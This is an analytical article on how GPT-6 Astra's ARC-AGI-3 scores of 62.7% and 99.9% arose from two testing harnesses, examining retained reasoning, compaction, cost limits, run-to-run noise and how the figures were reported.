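The adapter preserves what ARC Prize calls "the opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". ARC Prize can store an encrypted block and send it back, but can't read it. Developers can ask OpenAI for a summary of the reasoning, but not for the reasoning itself. They also can't read the condensed version that compaction produces.

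This makes the adapter runs harder to study. Under the Standard harness, everything Astra carries from one turn to the next is text that ARC Prize can read, so a researcher can check whether Astra wrote down a rule before using it. With the adapter, the researcher sees the moves and visible replies but not the rest of the memory. If Astra learns a rule on level 3 and applies it on level 7, the researcher may be unable to tell whether it remembered the rule or worked it out again.

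### What stays the same

Both harnesses use the same games, available actions and scoring formula. ARC Prize's testing policy distinguishes them only by how they manage context, and ARC Prize presents their scores side by side. ARC Prize says its open-source testing repository documents both harnesses.

The adapter doesn't add code tools either. ARC Prize doesn't list any among the adapter's features, and its general rule is to leave them out. Astra still has to simulate the mechanisms of s5i5 in its own reasoning, but it can keep the results. The code sandbox that ARC Prize gave Astra in another test was part of a separate harness called PRO-LONG.

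Neither the post nor the policy says whether the adapter's prompt also asks the model for notes, so the instructions may differ slightly.

### OpenAI's experiment in July

OpenAI tested both features on GPT-5.6 Sol before Astra came out. Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled the company, because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. OpenAI looked through some of Sol's attempts and concluded that much of its confusion came from the harness. Sol could not see "the plans, insights, or thoughts" behind its past moves, so it had to work out the game again after every action. In long games, it could no longer see its early moves either.

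On 29 July 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of two harnesses on the 25 Public games, with Sol at max effort. One was the official harness. The other was OpenAI's own version, which used the Responses API with retained reasoning and compaction turned on.

| | Official harness | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | Discarded after each action | Retained |
| Old turns | Deleted beyond 175,000 characters | Condensed, with a limit of 175,000 tokens |
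| Score on the Public set | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Output tokens | About six times as many | About one-sixth as many |

The two limits are nearly equal for text that consists mostly of grids.

The score nearly tripled, but the gain could have come from a minority of the games. Going from zero to full marks on about six of the 25 games would account for the whole 25-point rise. OpenAI shows one game in which Sol solved all six levels with the new harness, while no frontier model on that game's leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. Completing only the first of six levels earns at most 4.8% on the game.

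Sol's official score of 7.8% doesn't belong in this comparison, because official scores come from the Semi-Private set. Measured from 7.8%, the gain would look almost fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with two official scores, Sol's 7.8% and the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so neither comparison uses the same games. With the official harness, Sol did worse on the Semi-Private set than on the Public one, the reverse of what ARC Prize now expects.

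OpenAI's result is credible, even though the company had an interest in showing that its model was better than its official score and didn't state in its post how many runs it made. Anyone with API access can test the same settings on the Public games, and ARC Prize later found an even larger gap for Astra in its own tests.

Besides losing its earlier reasoning, Sol may have done badly with the official harness because its training gave it little need to learn to write complete notes for itself. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex. A model with more practice at taking notes might lose less under the Standard harness, even if it reasoned no better.

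### Why better memory saves tokens and time

A model that doesn't keep its reasoning between moves has to redo it on every move. In a hypothetical example, a model needs 5,000 tokens to work out how a game functions and another 500 to choose each move. Starting over each time takes 5,500 tokens per move, or 220,000 for 40 moves. If the model keeps its reasoning, it uses the 5,000 tokens only once, and the total falls to 25,000.

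The real saving is usually smaller than this ninefold difference, because past frames and notes spare a model some of the repeated work under the Standard harness, and new levels require new thinking under either harness. But the example shows how Sol could get further in the games with a sixth of the output. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning as output, so repeated thinking raises the output count.

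Total tokens may fall by less than output tokens because each new request includes the model's retained reasoning as input. ARC Prize reported that Astra used about half as many total tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games that both harnesses solved.

Less thinking per move also saves time, since a model produces its output one token after another. OpenAI noticed that Sol spent less time before each action once it kept its reasoning. The official software's 12-hour limit allows 240 moves at three minutes each, or 1,440 at 30 seconds each. Some of the adapter's advantage could therefore come from finishing games that a slower player would run out of time to finish. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own version had the same time limit.

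### Which feature made the difference

OpenAI's experiment doesn't separate the effects of retained reasoning and compaction. Doing so would take four conditions, and OpenAI published scores for only two. ARC Prize's results for Astra don't separate the two effects either. In the table below, Sol's scores come from the Public set and Astra's best scores from the Semi-Private set.

| | Old turns deleted | Old turns condensed |
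|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning discarded** | Sol 13.3%, Astra 62.7% | No score published |
| **Reasoning retained** | No score published | Sol 38.3%, Astra 99.9% |

OpenAI reports that when it first retained Sol's reasoning, Sol thought for less time per move, learned better over the course of a game and followed more coherent strategies. When OpenAI then replaced truncation with compaction, Sol preserved more of what it had learned in long runs and scored higher with fewer output tokens. Both features apparently helped, but OpenAI gives no score for retained reasoning without compaction, so the 25 points can't be divided between them.

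The two effects may also depend on each other. Retained reasoning fills the context window faster, so it could help much less with truncation than with compaction. Compaction could help less without retained reasoning, because there would be less to condense.

Running the missing conditions looks feasible. For GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI offers a setting that makes the model ignore reasoning from earlier turns, and compaction has a separate setting, so a tester could turn on either feature alone. The guide doesn't list GPT-6 Astra as supporting the reasoning setting, but a tester could probably get the same result by leaving the encrypted blocks out of each request.

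Researchers could also get a partial answer from existing runs. The Standard harness deletes nothing for roughly the first 40 turns of a game, and the adapter condenses nothing until the conversation reaches the threshold. Before either happens, retained reasoning is the only documented difference between the two harnesses. ARC Prize publishes replays of individual games, so researchers could compare how many actions Astra needed early on under each harness. This comparison would probably understate the value of retained reasoning, because the first levels are the easiest and need the least planning.

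### How the adapter became an official condition

When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize kept provider-specific settings out of its official scores. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize first responded that a standardised approach ensured fair comparisons. François Chollet then accepted general-purpose API settings in principle and said ARC Prize had already had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI", especially about compaction, so the two organisations had been discussing how to test OpenAI's models before the results came out.

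The Decoder described a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered. OpenAI advises developers to use the Responses API rather than the older Chat Completions API, retain reasoning, and turn on compaction.

Five weeks after the July post, ARC Prize released Astra's scores and announced "a new provider adapter harness" in the X post that Marcus reproduced. The adapter uses the same two features that OpenAI had tested on Sol. ARC Prize doesn't mention the July experiment in its post on Astra, but given the matching features and Chollet's remarks, the adapter very likely grew out of those discussions.

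ARC Prize also promised to report results from both harnesses from then on and to label each one. Its testing policy now defines both harnesses, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that a result can come from either.

### Adapters for other companies' models

ARC Prize defines the adapter broadly enough to cover any provider. The adapter uses "provider-designed context-management features", such as retained reasoning and compaction, so the exact features can differ between providers.

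Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* explains that Anthropic and Google also return encrypted records connected with their models' reasoning, which developers can send back but not read. The example in xAI's *Advanced API Usage* shows that xAI's compaction, like OpenAI's, returns an encrypted item for the next request.

ARC Prize can't simply reuse OpenAI's adapter for these models, because one company's service can't read another's encrypted reasoning. OpenAI even removes retained reasoning when a developer switches between its own model families. It describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

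ARC Prize's documentation lists model configurations for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It doesn't describe how the adapter works for each of them, and the testing policy doesn't cover providers that offer only retained reasoning or only compaction. An adapter score could therefore reflect both features for one model but only retained reasoning for another.

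Mozilla AI argues that scores obtained with a provider's own features measure the model together with the provider's memory system and custom environment for running code. Mozilla AI has an interest in this argument because it is building a competing tool for developers who don't want to depend on one provider. The argument applies to the adapter's memory, since each provider decides how its service condenses a conversation, but not to running code, which ARC Prize leaves off by default.

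## How the September runs were made and the best score chosen

ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 Semi-Private games twelve times, once at each of the six reasoning efforts under each of the two harnesses. The two scores in ARC Prize's summary, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the highest under each harness.

### Rules for an official run

ARC Prize calls the scores from its own tests "verified", to distinguish them from scores that companies and researchers report themselves. ARC Prize's testing policy sets these rules:

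- The model plays the Semi-Private games, and its provider must have agreed to retain no data.
- ARC Prize uses a single run and does not average scores across runs.
- It works out the cost from the provider's public retail prices.
- It publishes replays of the model's games.
- It publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the release.
- If it leaves out a reasoning effort, it says so and explains why.

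The policy's ban on donor influence also covers in-kind gifts, such as API credits. Its conflict-of-interest rules apply to board members and staff, and cover shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs.

The rule on omitted efforts came up in June, when the API kept timing out during a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at max effort on the older ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's X thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists that score as missing and explains why. Astra has scores for all six efforts.

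It is also fairly clear from the thread that Astra received a revised prompt. ARC Prize had noticed that GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only an action name, so it rewrote the prompt to tell models explicitly that they could carry context forward. About three months before Astra's runs, it announced that it would use the new wording from then on.

ARC Prize dates the GPT-6 results 2 September, the day before the release, so it evidently tested Astra before the public could use it.

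Replays are of limited use for checking the two headline scores. ARC Prize can't show a Semi-Private game to the public without revealing it, and the games it discusses in its post on Astra (s5i5, wa30 and tu93) all come from the Public set. Outsiders can watch Astra play those games and test it on them with the published code, but they have to trust ARC Prize for the official scores.

### Whether OpenAI funds ARC Prize

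OpenAI is not among the donors listed in a March 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Contribute to Open AI Progress*. The list includes Google, at $100,000, and smaller AI companies such as Nous Research and Prime Intellect.

OpenAI's absence from that list doesn't prove that it gave nothing, because the list was incomplete. It leaves out xAI, which ARC Prize has featured as a supporter on its homepage. AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, a profile with figures dated August 2026, reports $1 million from xAI and $2 million from Ndea, the AI company that Chollet and Knoop founded. ARC Prize also announced in November 2025 that five AI labs were sponsoring it and that their money would pay for more and better ARC-AGI-3 games. Still, Google and xAI, the large AI companies known to have given money, compete with OpenAI and had no obvious interest in a high score for Astra.

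Under the policy, companies can also donate free use of their models, and ARC Prize promises to disclose such donations. At retail prices, Astra's twelve runs cost $358,503. In June, ARC Prize had decided against retesting six models with the new prompt because that would have cost about $40,000. It probably needed help with a bill nine times as large, so OpenAI may have donated credits, but ARC Prize's post doesn't say who paid.

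The donation page is also in some tension with the promise that donors get no special influence over the benchmarks. It lists, among the benefits of giving, a chance for selected donors to join advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria" and for large donors to join the board. These benefits concern future benchmarks and don't cast doubt on how ARC Prize counted Astra's moves.

### The twelve results

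| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | **62.7%** | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | **99.9%** | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

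ARC Prize describes the change from 62.7% to 99.9% as an increase in Astra's "best observed score". Each figure is the best of six runs with one harness, each at a different effort level. The testing policy has no rule about which effort level's score to put in the headline, but ARC Prize published all twelve results.

The headline scores come from different effort levels and are 37.2 points apart. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 at low and averages 53.7. Comparing the best score from each column understates the gap at every effort level except max.

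Choosing the best score also raises the Standard result much more than the adapter result. The best of the six Standard scores is 18.0 points above their average of 44.7%, while the best of the six adapter scores is only 1.6 points above their average of 98.3%.

Most of those 18 points come from giving Astra more time to think, which is a legitimate way to raise a score. If ARC Prize had decided beforehand to report only max effort, it would have published a Standard score of 62.7% and an adapter score of 98.6%. Picking the highest score afterwards instead added nothing to the Standard score and 1.3 points to the adapter score.

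OpenAI's launch post seems to have changed in the same way. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft sent to journalists under embargo gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's adapter run at max effort. The published post gave the higher figure, consistent with its note that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

### How much could be luck

A model can play the same game differently each time, so a second run at the same effort would probably give a slightly different score. ARC Prize ran each combination of effort and harness once, so its table can't show how much scores vary between runs. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run.

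Noise of that size could explain every difference among the adapter scores. One game is worth 1.8 points, so the full range, from 96.7% to 99.9%, is less than two games, and the difference between max and high is less than one. The table is not good evidence that Astra plays better at high effort than at max.

Under the Standard harness there is more room for luck, because many games could go either way. A rough calculation puts a limit on it. Suppose that each game were all or nothing and that Astra had a 62.7% chance of full marks in every one. The standard deviation of the score across 55 games would then be

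√(0.627 × 0.373 / 55) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

The true figure is probably lower. Partial scores reduce the variation, and so do games that Astra would always solve or always fail.

With noise that large, the difference between two Standard runs would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. The order of the top three Standard scores (62.7%, 59.3% and 54.8%) could then be due to chance, but the 35.9-point gap between the harnesses at max effort would still be more than five standard deviations. The worst adapter run beat the best Standard run by 34 points.

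This calculation assumes that luck in one game is independent of luck in the next. An API outage or a software bug could spoil many games in the same run, and only repeated runs would reveal that. Such a fault seems unlikely to have affected all six Standard runs and none of the six adapter runs, unless it was in the Standard harness itself.

TNW also found that Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, 3.3 points above the figure in the table. The higher figure could come from another run or an early count, or it could be a mistake. TNW treats the table as the primary record.

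### Why no reasoning beat a little reasoning

Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none and 17.5% at low. Even with the generous estimate of noise above, this 17.7-point difference is about two standard deviations, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. ARC Prize doesn't comment on the difference.

How the harness handles memory may explain the result. With no hidden reasoning, Astra has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, Astra can think briefly in private and then reply with only an action, and the harness discards that private thinking. A model that thinks a little in private could therefore retain less than one that does all its thinking in its visible replies.

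ARC Prize's description in June of how GPT models tended to return only an action fits this explanation. The adapter scores fit it too. With the adapter, Astra keeps its hidden reasoning, and it scored slightly higher at low effort (98.0%) than at none (96.7%). Anyone could test the idea by comparing how much Astra wrote per turn at each effort level in replays of the Public games.

A technical fault in the low-effort run is another possibility. When a model fails to produce complete output, ARC Prize counts the remaining tasks as incorrect, according to a note on its leaderboard, but it reports no such failure for Astra.

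### Why thinking less often cost more

With the adapter, max effort was the cheapest setting, even though more reasoning means more output to pay for. The cost rose with each step down in effort, from $17,332 at max to $23,457 at none. Under the Standard harness, the run at none cost nearly twice as much as the run at max.

The likely reason is that a model that thinks less needs more moves, and every move costs money. TNW gives Astra's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Once the Standard harness's window is full, each request contains roughly 175,000 tokens of history. That input alone costs $1.75 a move before discounts.

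Failed levels can take especially many moves because the harness stops a model only at five times the human baseline, or about 470 moves on an average Public level.

This could also explain why the low-effort Standard run cost less than the runs at medium and none, despite scoring worst. If Astra got stuck on early levels, it would have used up its allowance there and never reached the later ones. ARC Prize doesn't publish action counts for each effort, so this is a guess.

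With the adapter, Astra solved nearly every level at every effort setting, so failed levels can't account for much of the cost. At max effort, the savings from making fewer moves seem to have offset the cost of the extra thinking.

### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's policy limits the cost of a Semi-Private run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs exceeded that limit, costing between $17,332 and $49,791.

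ARC Prize doesn't explain this in its post on Astra, in the policy or on the leaderboard. The policy mentions Astra's results and still contains the limit. The leaderboard page describes both harnesses and still has a note that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. Most likely, ARC Prize dropped the limit in practice and forgot to change the text.

The limit never suited this benchmark well. *ARC-AGI-3*, the April report, already put the cost of testing a model that reasons at length at "tens of thousands of dollars". When the cost of testing Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit in June, ARC Prize said so and promised a fixed maximum cost per game. If such a maximum existed in September, it must have been at least $905, the average cost per game in Astra's most expensive run.

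ARC Prize once reported scores within and above the limit separately. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the $10,000 limit. Chollet listed o3's 87.5% score separately because that configuration used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize has published no score for Astra within the limit.

Enforcing the $10,000 limit would have made both headline scores much lower. If every game in a run cost the same, the limit would have paid for about 29 of the 55 games in the best adapter run and 21 in the best Standard run. With the unplayed games counted as failures, the scores would have been about 53% and 24%. Astra would still have done much better with the adapter, but neither score would be a good measure of its ability. The extra spending matters more in comparisons with models that ARC Prize stopped testing at $10,000 or chose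 to test within that limit.

### Which games are harder

ARC Prize compares Public and Semi-Private scores to detect overfitting and leaks. A higher score on the Semi-Private games than on the Public ones should arouse suspicion if the Semi-Private games are harder, but is normal if they are easier.

The current policy treats the Public games as harder, unlike the April report. As late as June, ARC Prize still used the April account to explain why Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the Public games and only 1.4% on the Semi-Private ones.

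GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on the Public set also suggests this. But OpenAI measured that score itself, while ARC Prize measured the Semi-Private one, so the Opus comparison is better evidence.

The evidence therefore favours the April account over the policy, at least for weak players. Models with scores this low earn most of their points on early levels, and the order could be different for a model that finishes whole games. ARC Prize also tested people on the Semi-Private games, so it could settle the question for human players by publishing their solve rates. It ran Astra on the Public set too, but its post doesn't give those scores, so readers can't apply ARC Prize's own check to Astra.

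### What the speed and token figures cover

ARC Prize reports that the adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast as the Standard runs and used 49% fewer tokens. It compared only the 167 pairs of runs in which Astra solved the same game at the same effort under both harnesses. The pairs came from both the Public and Semi-Private sets.

If Astra played all 80 games at all six efforts, there were 480 possible pairs, and the 167 compared are about 35% of them. In most of the others, Astra solved the game with the adapter and failed it under the Standard harness. The 167 pairs probably overrepresent easier games and higher efforts, where the Standard harness did best.

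Restricting the comparison to solved games helps by excluding failed runs that can look fast and cheap because they ended early. But it also excludes long failures, in which Astra may have spent hours and thousands of dollars under the Standard harness. The savings across all games could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

Costs give a rough check on the 49% saving in tokens because they cover every Semi-Private game, solved or not. The six adapter runs cost $118,336 in total, 51% less than the $240,167 for the six Standard runs. The two percentages needn't match, since output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

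Time fell by about 73% and tokens by about 49%, probably because the adapter mainly saves output, which takes a model much longer to produce than input takes to read. Recorded time also depends on how busy OpenAI's servers were, so the 3.66 figure is less exact than it looks.

The 167 pairs also help explain the 62.7% score. Astra solved nearly every Semi-Private game with the adapter. If it did about as well on the Public games, the 167 pairs include nearly every game it solved under the Standard harness, which means it finished only a little over a third of its Standard games, counting all efforts together. This supports the view that the Standard harness lowered Astra's score mainly because Astra left more levels unfinished, and less because it wasted moves on levels it completed.

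### What a human player costs

ARC Prize compares Astra's costs with what it paid human testers. It calculates that the lowest session fee, $115, comes to $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. The best adapter run cost $342 per game, about 27 times as much, and the best Standard run cost $475 per game, about 37 times as much.

The cost gap is smaller per solved game, because people succeeded only 42% of the time on the Public games. ARC Prize paid them about $35 per solved game, including the bonus, or about $42 at the highest session fee of $140. Astra with the adapter therefore cost roughly eight to ten times as much per solved game.

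ARC Prize also estimates what the energy a player's brain uses would cost as electricity. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 0.067 cents per attempted game. ARC Prize calls this a closer proxy for comparison with AI, but Astra's retail price also covers OpenAI's computers, its staff and any profit. Dividing that price by the brain's electricity cost would make Astra look about 500,000 times as expensive as a brain. A fair comparison would require knowing how much electricity Astra used, which ARC Prize doesn't report.

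## Why ARC Prize's analysis opens with 62.7%

ARC Prize hasn't explained why its analysis opens with the lower score. Its stated reasons for keeping the Standard harness may explain the order, but that is an inference. ARC Prize also doesn't always lead with the lower score, since its results index lists only the higher ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-6.

### Which score appears where

The first sentence of ARC Prize's post on Astra gives the 62.7% score, at a cost of $26,000, and then the 99.9% score, at $19,000. The results section and the table columns use the same order. ARC Prize's announcement on X also put 63% before 99%.

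In the next point of the post's summary, ARC Prize writes that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, but doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize explains much further down that this figure comes from an adapter run, so someone who reads only the summary could easily connect it with the 62.7% score.

The results index has the same problem. ARC Prize lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, and in late November the index showed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The first score comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, but ARC Prize doesn't say so in the index, even though it promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result. It seems to list the highest score from either harness. For example, it lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, which matches the adapter score that Faisal reports, not the model's much lower Standard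 score.

OpenAI doesn't mention 62.7% on its launch page. Near the top, it writes that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and it repeats the figure in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI says that the Responses API harness "changes two settings to better match real-world performance" and that the changes don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI doesn't name the two settings there, give Astra's score without the changes, or warn that the other two models in the row were tested with a different harness.

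The page also quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". He doesn't mention the harness in the quotation, so ARC Prize is itself responsible for some of the missing labels.

In the first days, *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported 98.6%, an embargoed figure from materials that OpenAI had supplied before the launch. OpenAI later replaced it with 99.9%. Both figures come from the adapter, so the replacement has no bearing on the gap between the harnesses.

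| Figure | Where it appeared | What it most likely is |
|---|---|---|
| 62.7% | ARC Prize's post | Standard harness, max effort |
| 63% | ARC Prize on X | The same score, rounded |
| 66% | A post by Chollet | Unknown |
| 98.6% | OpenAI's embargoed draft | Provider Adapter, max effort |
| 99.9% | ARC Prize's post and OpenAI's launch page | Provider Adapter, high effort |
| 99.95% | ARC Prize's results index | The same run, with another decimal |
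| 99.99% | TNW's account of OpenAI's page | A slip for 99.9% |

The 99.9% and 99.95% figures are compatible because a score such as 99.946% would round to both. TNW noticed the 66% figure, which Chollet may have taken from one of Astra's unpublished runs on the Public games.

### Possible reasons for the order

ARC Prize most likely put 62.7% first because it came from the Standard harness, the established condition. Until that day, ARC Prize's official scores had come from one shared interface, so readers could compare 62.7%, but not 99.9%, with earlier results. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* also opened with the lower of o3's two scores, 75.7%, and then gave the 87.5%.

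The post's section on the two harnesses fits this explanation. ARC Prize describes the Standard harness first, then presents the adapter as a way to answer "a separate question", which is how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

But ARC Prize calls both scores state of the art. It bases its whole comparison with human players on an adapter run, and its conclusion that Astra "clears this bar" fits 99.9% much better than 62.7%. It may also have listed the scores from lowest to highest without meaning anything by it. The order therefore doesn't show that ARC Prize considers 62.7% the real score and 99.9% a curiosity.

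### The case for a shared interface

ARC Prize gives three reasons for the Standard harness: every provider's model gets the same conditions, the model itself has to decide what to keep in its visible notes, and "a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 under these conditions".

Identical conditions reduce the risk that ARC Prize favours one company without meaning to, as it could if it chose settings separately for each. With a shared interface, a difference between two scores also can't come from one provider's better system for condensing old turns.

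But the same rule can lower one model's score more than another's. Suppose that two models understand the games equally well, but one writes down its conclusions every turn while the other replies with only the name of an action. Their adapter scores would be about the same, but the first would do much better under the Standard harness. This problem had led ARC Prize to rewrite its prompt. A Standard score therefore measures how well a model plays from its own notes. That is fair to compare across companies, but it is different from how well each model can learn a game.

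The argument about visible notes is weaker. ARC Prize says that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game. This is true in that every frame reaches the model once, but the harness later deletes old frames. Deciding what to remember is part of learning, so it is reasonable to test, but people don't normally do it by writing everything down.

The comparison with people matters because, according to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give humans and AI the same procedure, so that neither benefits from extra information or context. Its human testers had no scratch pad, which ARC Prize mentions when explaining why results with a code sandbox aren't comparable with theirs. But they did remember why they had made their earlier moves, and in this respect the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is. Neither harness reproduces the human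 test, because both let the model consult exact copies of recent frames, which people couldn't do.

The third reason is, as ARC Prize acknowledges, a belief about AGI. If the belief is right, a system that fails under the Standard harness isn't AGI yet, however well it does with an adapter. This view has some merit, because a generally capable system should cope with an awkward interface. If it knows that only its visible reply will be kept, it should write down what it needs there, much as people leave notes for the next shift at work.

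The belief lacks a human baseline. ARC Prize defines AGI by comparison with human abilities, but its claim that people can solve every game refers to people with normal memory. It never tested people under the Standard harness's conditions, so nobody knows how many would finish s5i5 if they forgot their reasoning after every click and had only their notes and the last 40 or so screens.

### Overfitting through harnesses

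In April, ARC Prize had a different argument for keeping harnesses out of its official scores. It wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* that the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence, which it understands as the ability to deal with problems a system wasn't specifically designed or trained for. A system built for these games would defeat that purpose, and the report describes two ways to build one:

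- **Task-specific overfitting:** someone who knows the Public games trains a model on them or designs a harness around them, and then tests it on the same games.
- **Domain-specific overfitting:** someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many imitations or by putting strategies and hand-picked tools into its harness.

In both cases, part of the score reflects the intelligence of the people who built the system. ARC Prize found evidence of this when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three Public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and tried the harnesses on the rest. With the Duke harness, for example, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concluded that future AGI systems wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding".

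This is a good argument against a harness that contains strategies for the games, but a weak one against the Provider Adapter, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of grids, buttons or levels. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, mostly for work unrelated to the games.

The April report predicted something like the adapter. ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harness research to move behind companies' APIs and eventually into their models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. The technique began as an outside wrapper around GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. Compaction has moved part of the way, since developers can now have the API condense a conversation instead of writing their own program to do it. Excluding compaction only because it used to be part of a harness would contradict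 the report's reasoning.

The argument does apply to training, but the choice of harness makes no difference there, because a company that trained its model on thousands of imitation games could raise its score under both harnesses. In the replies to a Hacker News comment by intenex, another user quotes Chollet's recollection that, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he expected a frontier model to saturate it in about a year, depending on how much companies explicitly targeted it. Astra did so in about half that time. In a footnote, OpenAI says only that the harness settings didn't target the benchmark. It doesn't say what Astra was trained on.

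### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI argued in July that the official harness discarded reasoning and old turns, and so tested OpenAI's models in a way they were neither trained nor deployed to work. It said a generic harness had also dropped its models' reasoning on at least one earlier public benchmark and produced surprisingly low scores. It advised anyone comparing models to rely on tests that use retained reasoning and compaction.

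This is persuasive for someone deciding whether to use Astra. A developer who wanted Astra to play games like these would turn the settings on, so the adapter score is the better guide to the results they would get. The September results also support OpenAI by showing that the harness's memory rules limited Astra a great deal. ARC Prize had written in April that the way models received the frames and the format of the API were "not limiting factors" for frontier models, but it hadn't tested the memory rules in the same way. With the adapter, Astra solved nearly everything even at the lowest effort setting, so its failures under the Standard harness are poor evidence that it couldn't understand the games.

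But OpenAI's point about training is less convincing for a test of general intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 tests how systems handle situations nobody prepared them for, so a lack of practice isn't much of an excuse. OpenAI could answer that the games were supposed to be unfamiliar, not the model's memory. That is reasonable for a test of how fast a model learns a game, but it doesn't do much to counter ARC Prize's belief that an AGI should cope with both.

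OpenAI also changes how it deploys its models. On Astra's launch page, it introduced an experimental Codex feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search its earlier context windows. OpenAI explained that each compaction can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and said the feature would become Astra's default within weeks. So by September, OpenAI wanted Astra to take notes during long coding jobs, which makes the Standard harness seem less foreign to Astra than it was to Sol, although Astra can't search deleted frames there. The adapter uses compaction, so it doesn't match how OpenAI planned to run Astra in Codex.

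OpenAI's advice is also hard to follow when the models come from different companies, because the first setting it recommends is its own Responses API.

### Chollet's reply

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to OpenAI's July results by ruling out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user could turn them on.

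Retained reasoning and compaction pass both parts of this test, because OpenAI built them for other purposes and offers them to any developer. A harness with advice about rotating mechanisms would fail, as would a memory mode that OpenAI gave only to ARC Prize. The rule is sensible because it excludes the kind of help the April report raised concerns about without requiring ARC Prize to switch off ordinary product features.

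A harder case would be a feature that a company designed with benchmarks like this one in mind and then released to everyone, because outsiders would have trouble finding out why the company built it.

Chollet also admitted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue". He considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize's post on Astra meets this condition by naming both features and giving the cost of every run. The results index doesn't, since it lists neither the harness nor the cost. OpenAI's launch page mentions the changed settings in a footnote but omits the cost of the run.

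Clear reporting doesn't remove the parity problem. Suppose one company's model scores 95% with its adapter and another's scores 85%. The first model may be better at the games, or its provider may be better at condensing old conversations. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, even if they know the settings. A second score from the Standard harness helps because both models then have the same memory rules. This is the strongest reason for ARC Prize to keep the Standard harness after accepting the adapter, and it doesn't depend on any belief about AGI.

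In his reply, Chollet accepted that OpenAI's settings were legitimate, which implies that ARC Prize's official score for GPT-5.6 Sol understated what the model could do with them. The Decoder took this as a concession that the score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which goes somewhat further than what he said. The shared interface withheld such features from OpenAI's competitors too, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI did worse relative to them, unless Claude had access to memory features in ARC Prize's tests that Sol lacked. The Decoder described this as the open question in the dispute, and Chollet's reply, as reported, doesn't settle it.

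TNW drew a harsher conclusion from the September scores, arguing that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system" while OpenAI sells only a model. But OpenAI sells access to both, since retained reasoning and compaction come with the API, and TNW itself notes that any developer can use them. TNW's headline also overstates the harness's role by attributing the score to a harness and not the model. OpenAI turned on the same two features for Sol in July, and Sol still scored less than 40% on the Public games.

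### Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol

The comparison that spread most widely after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, which anyone reading across OpenAI's table would make. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had used the two figures without mentioning the harness.

The comparison is wrong because Astra is a newer model and also had memory features that Sol didn't have when ARC Prize tested it. The 92-point difference includes the effects of both.

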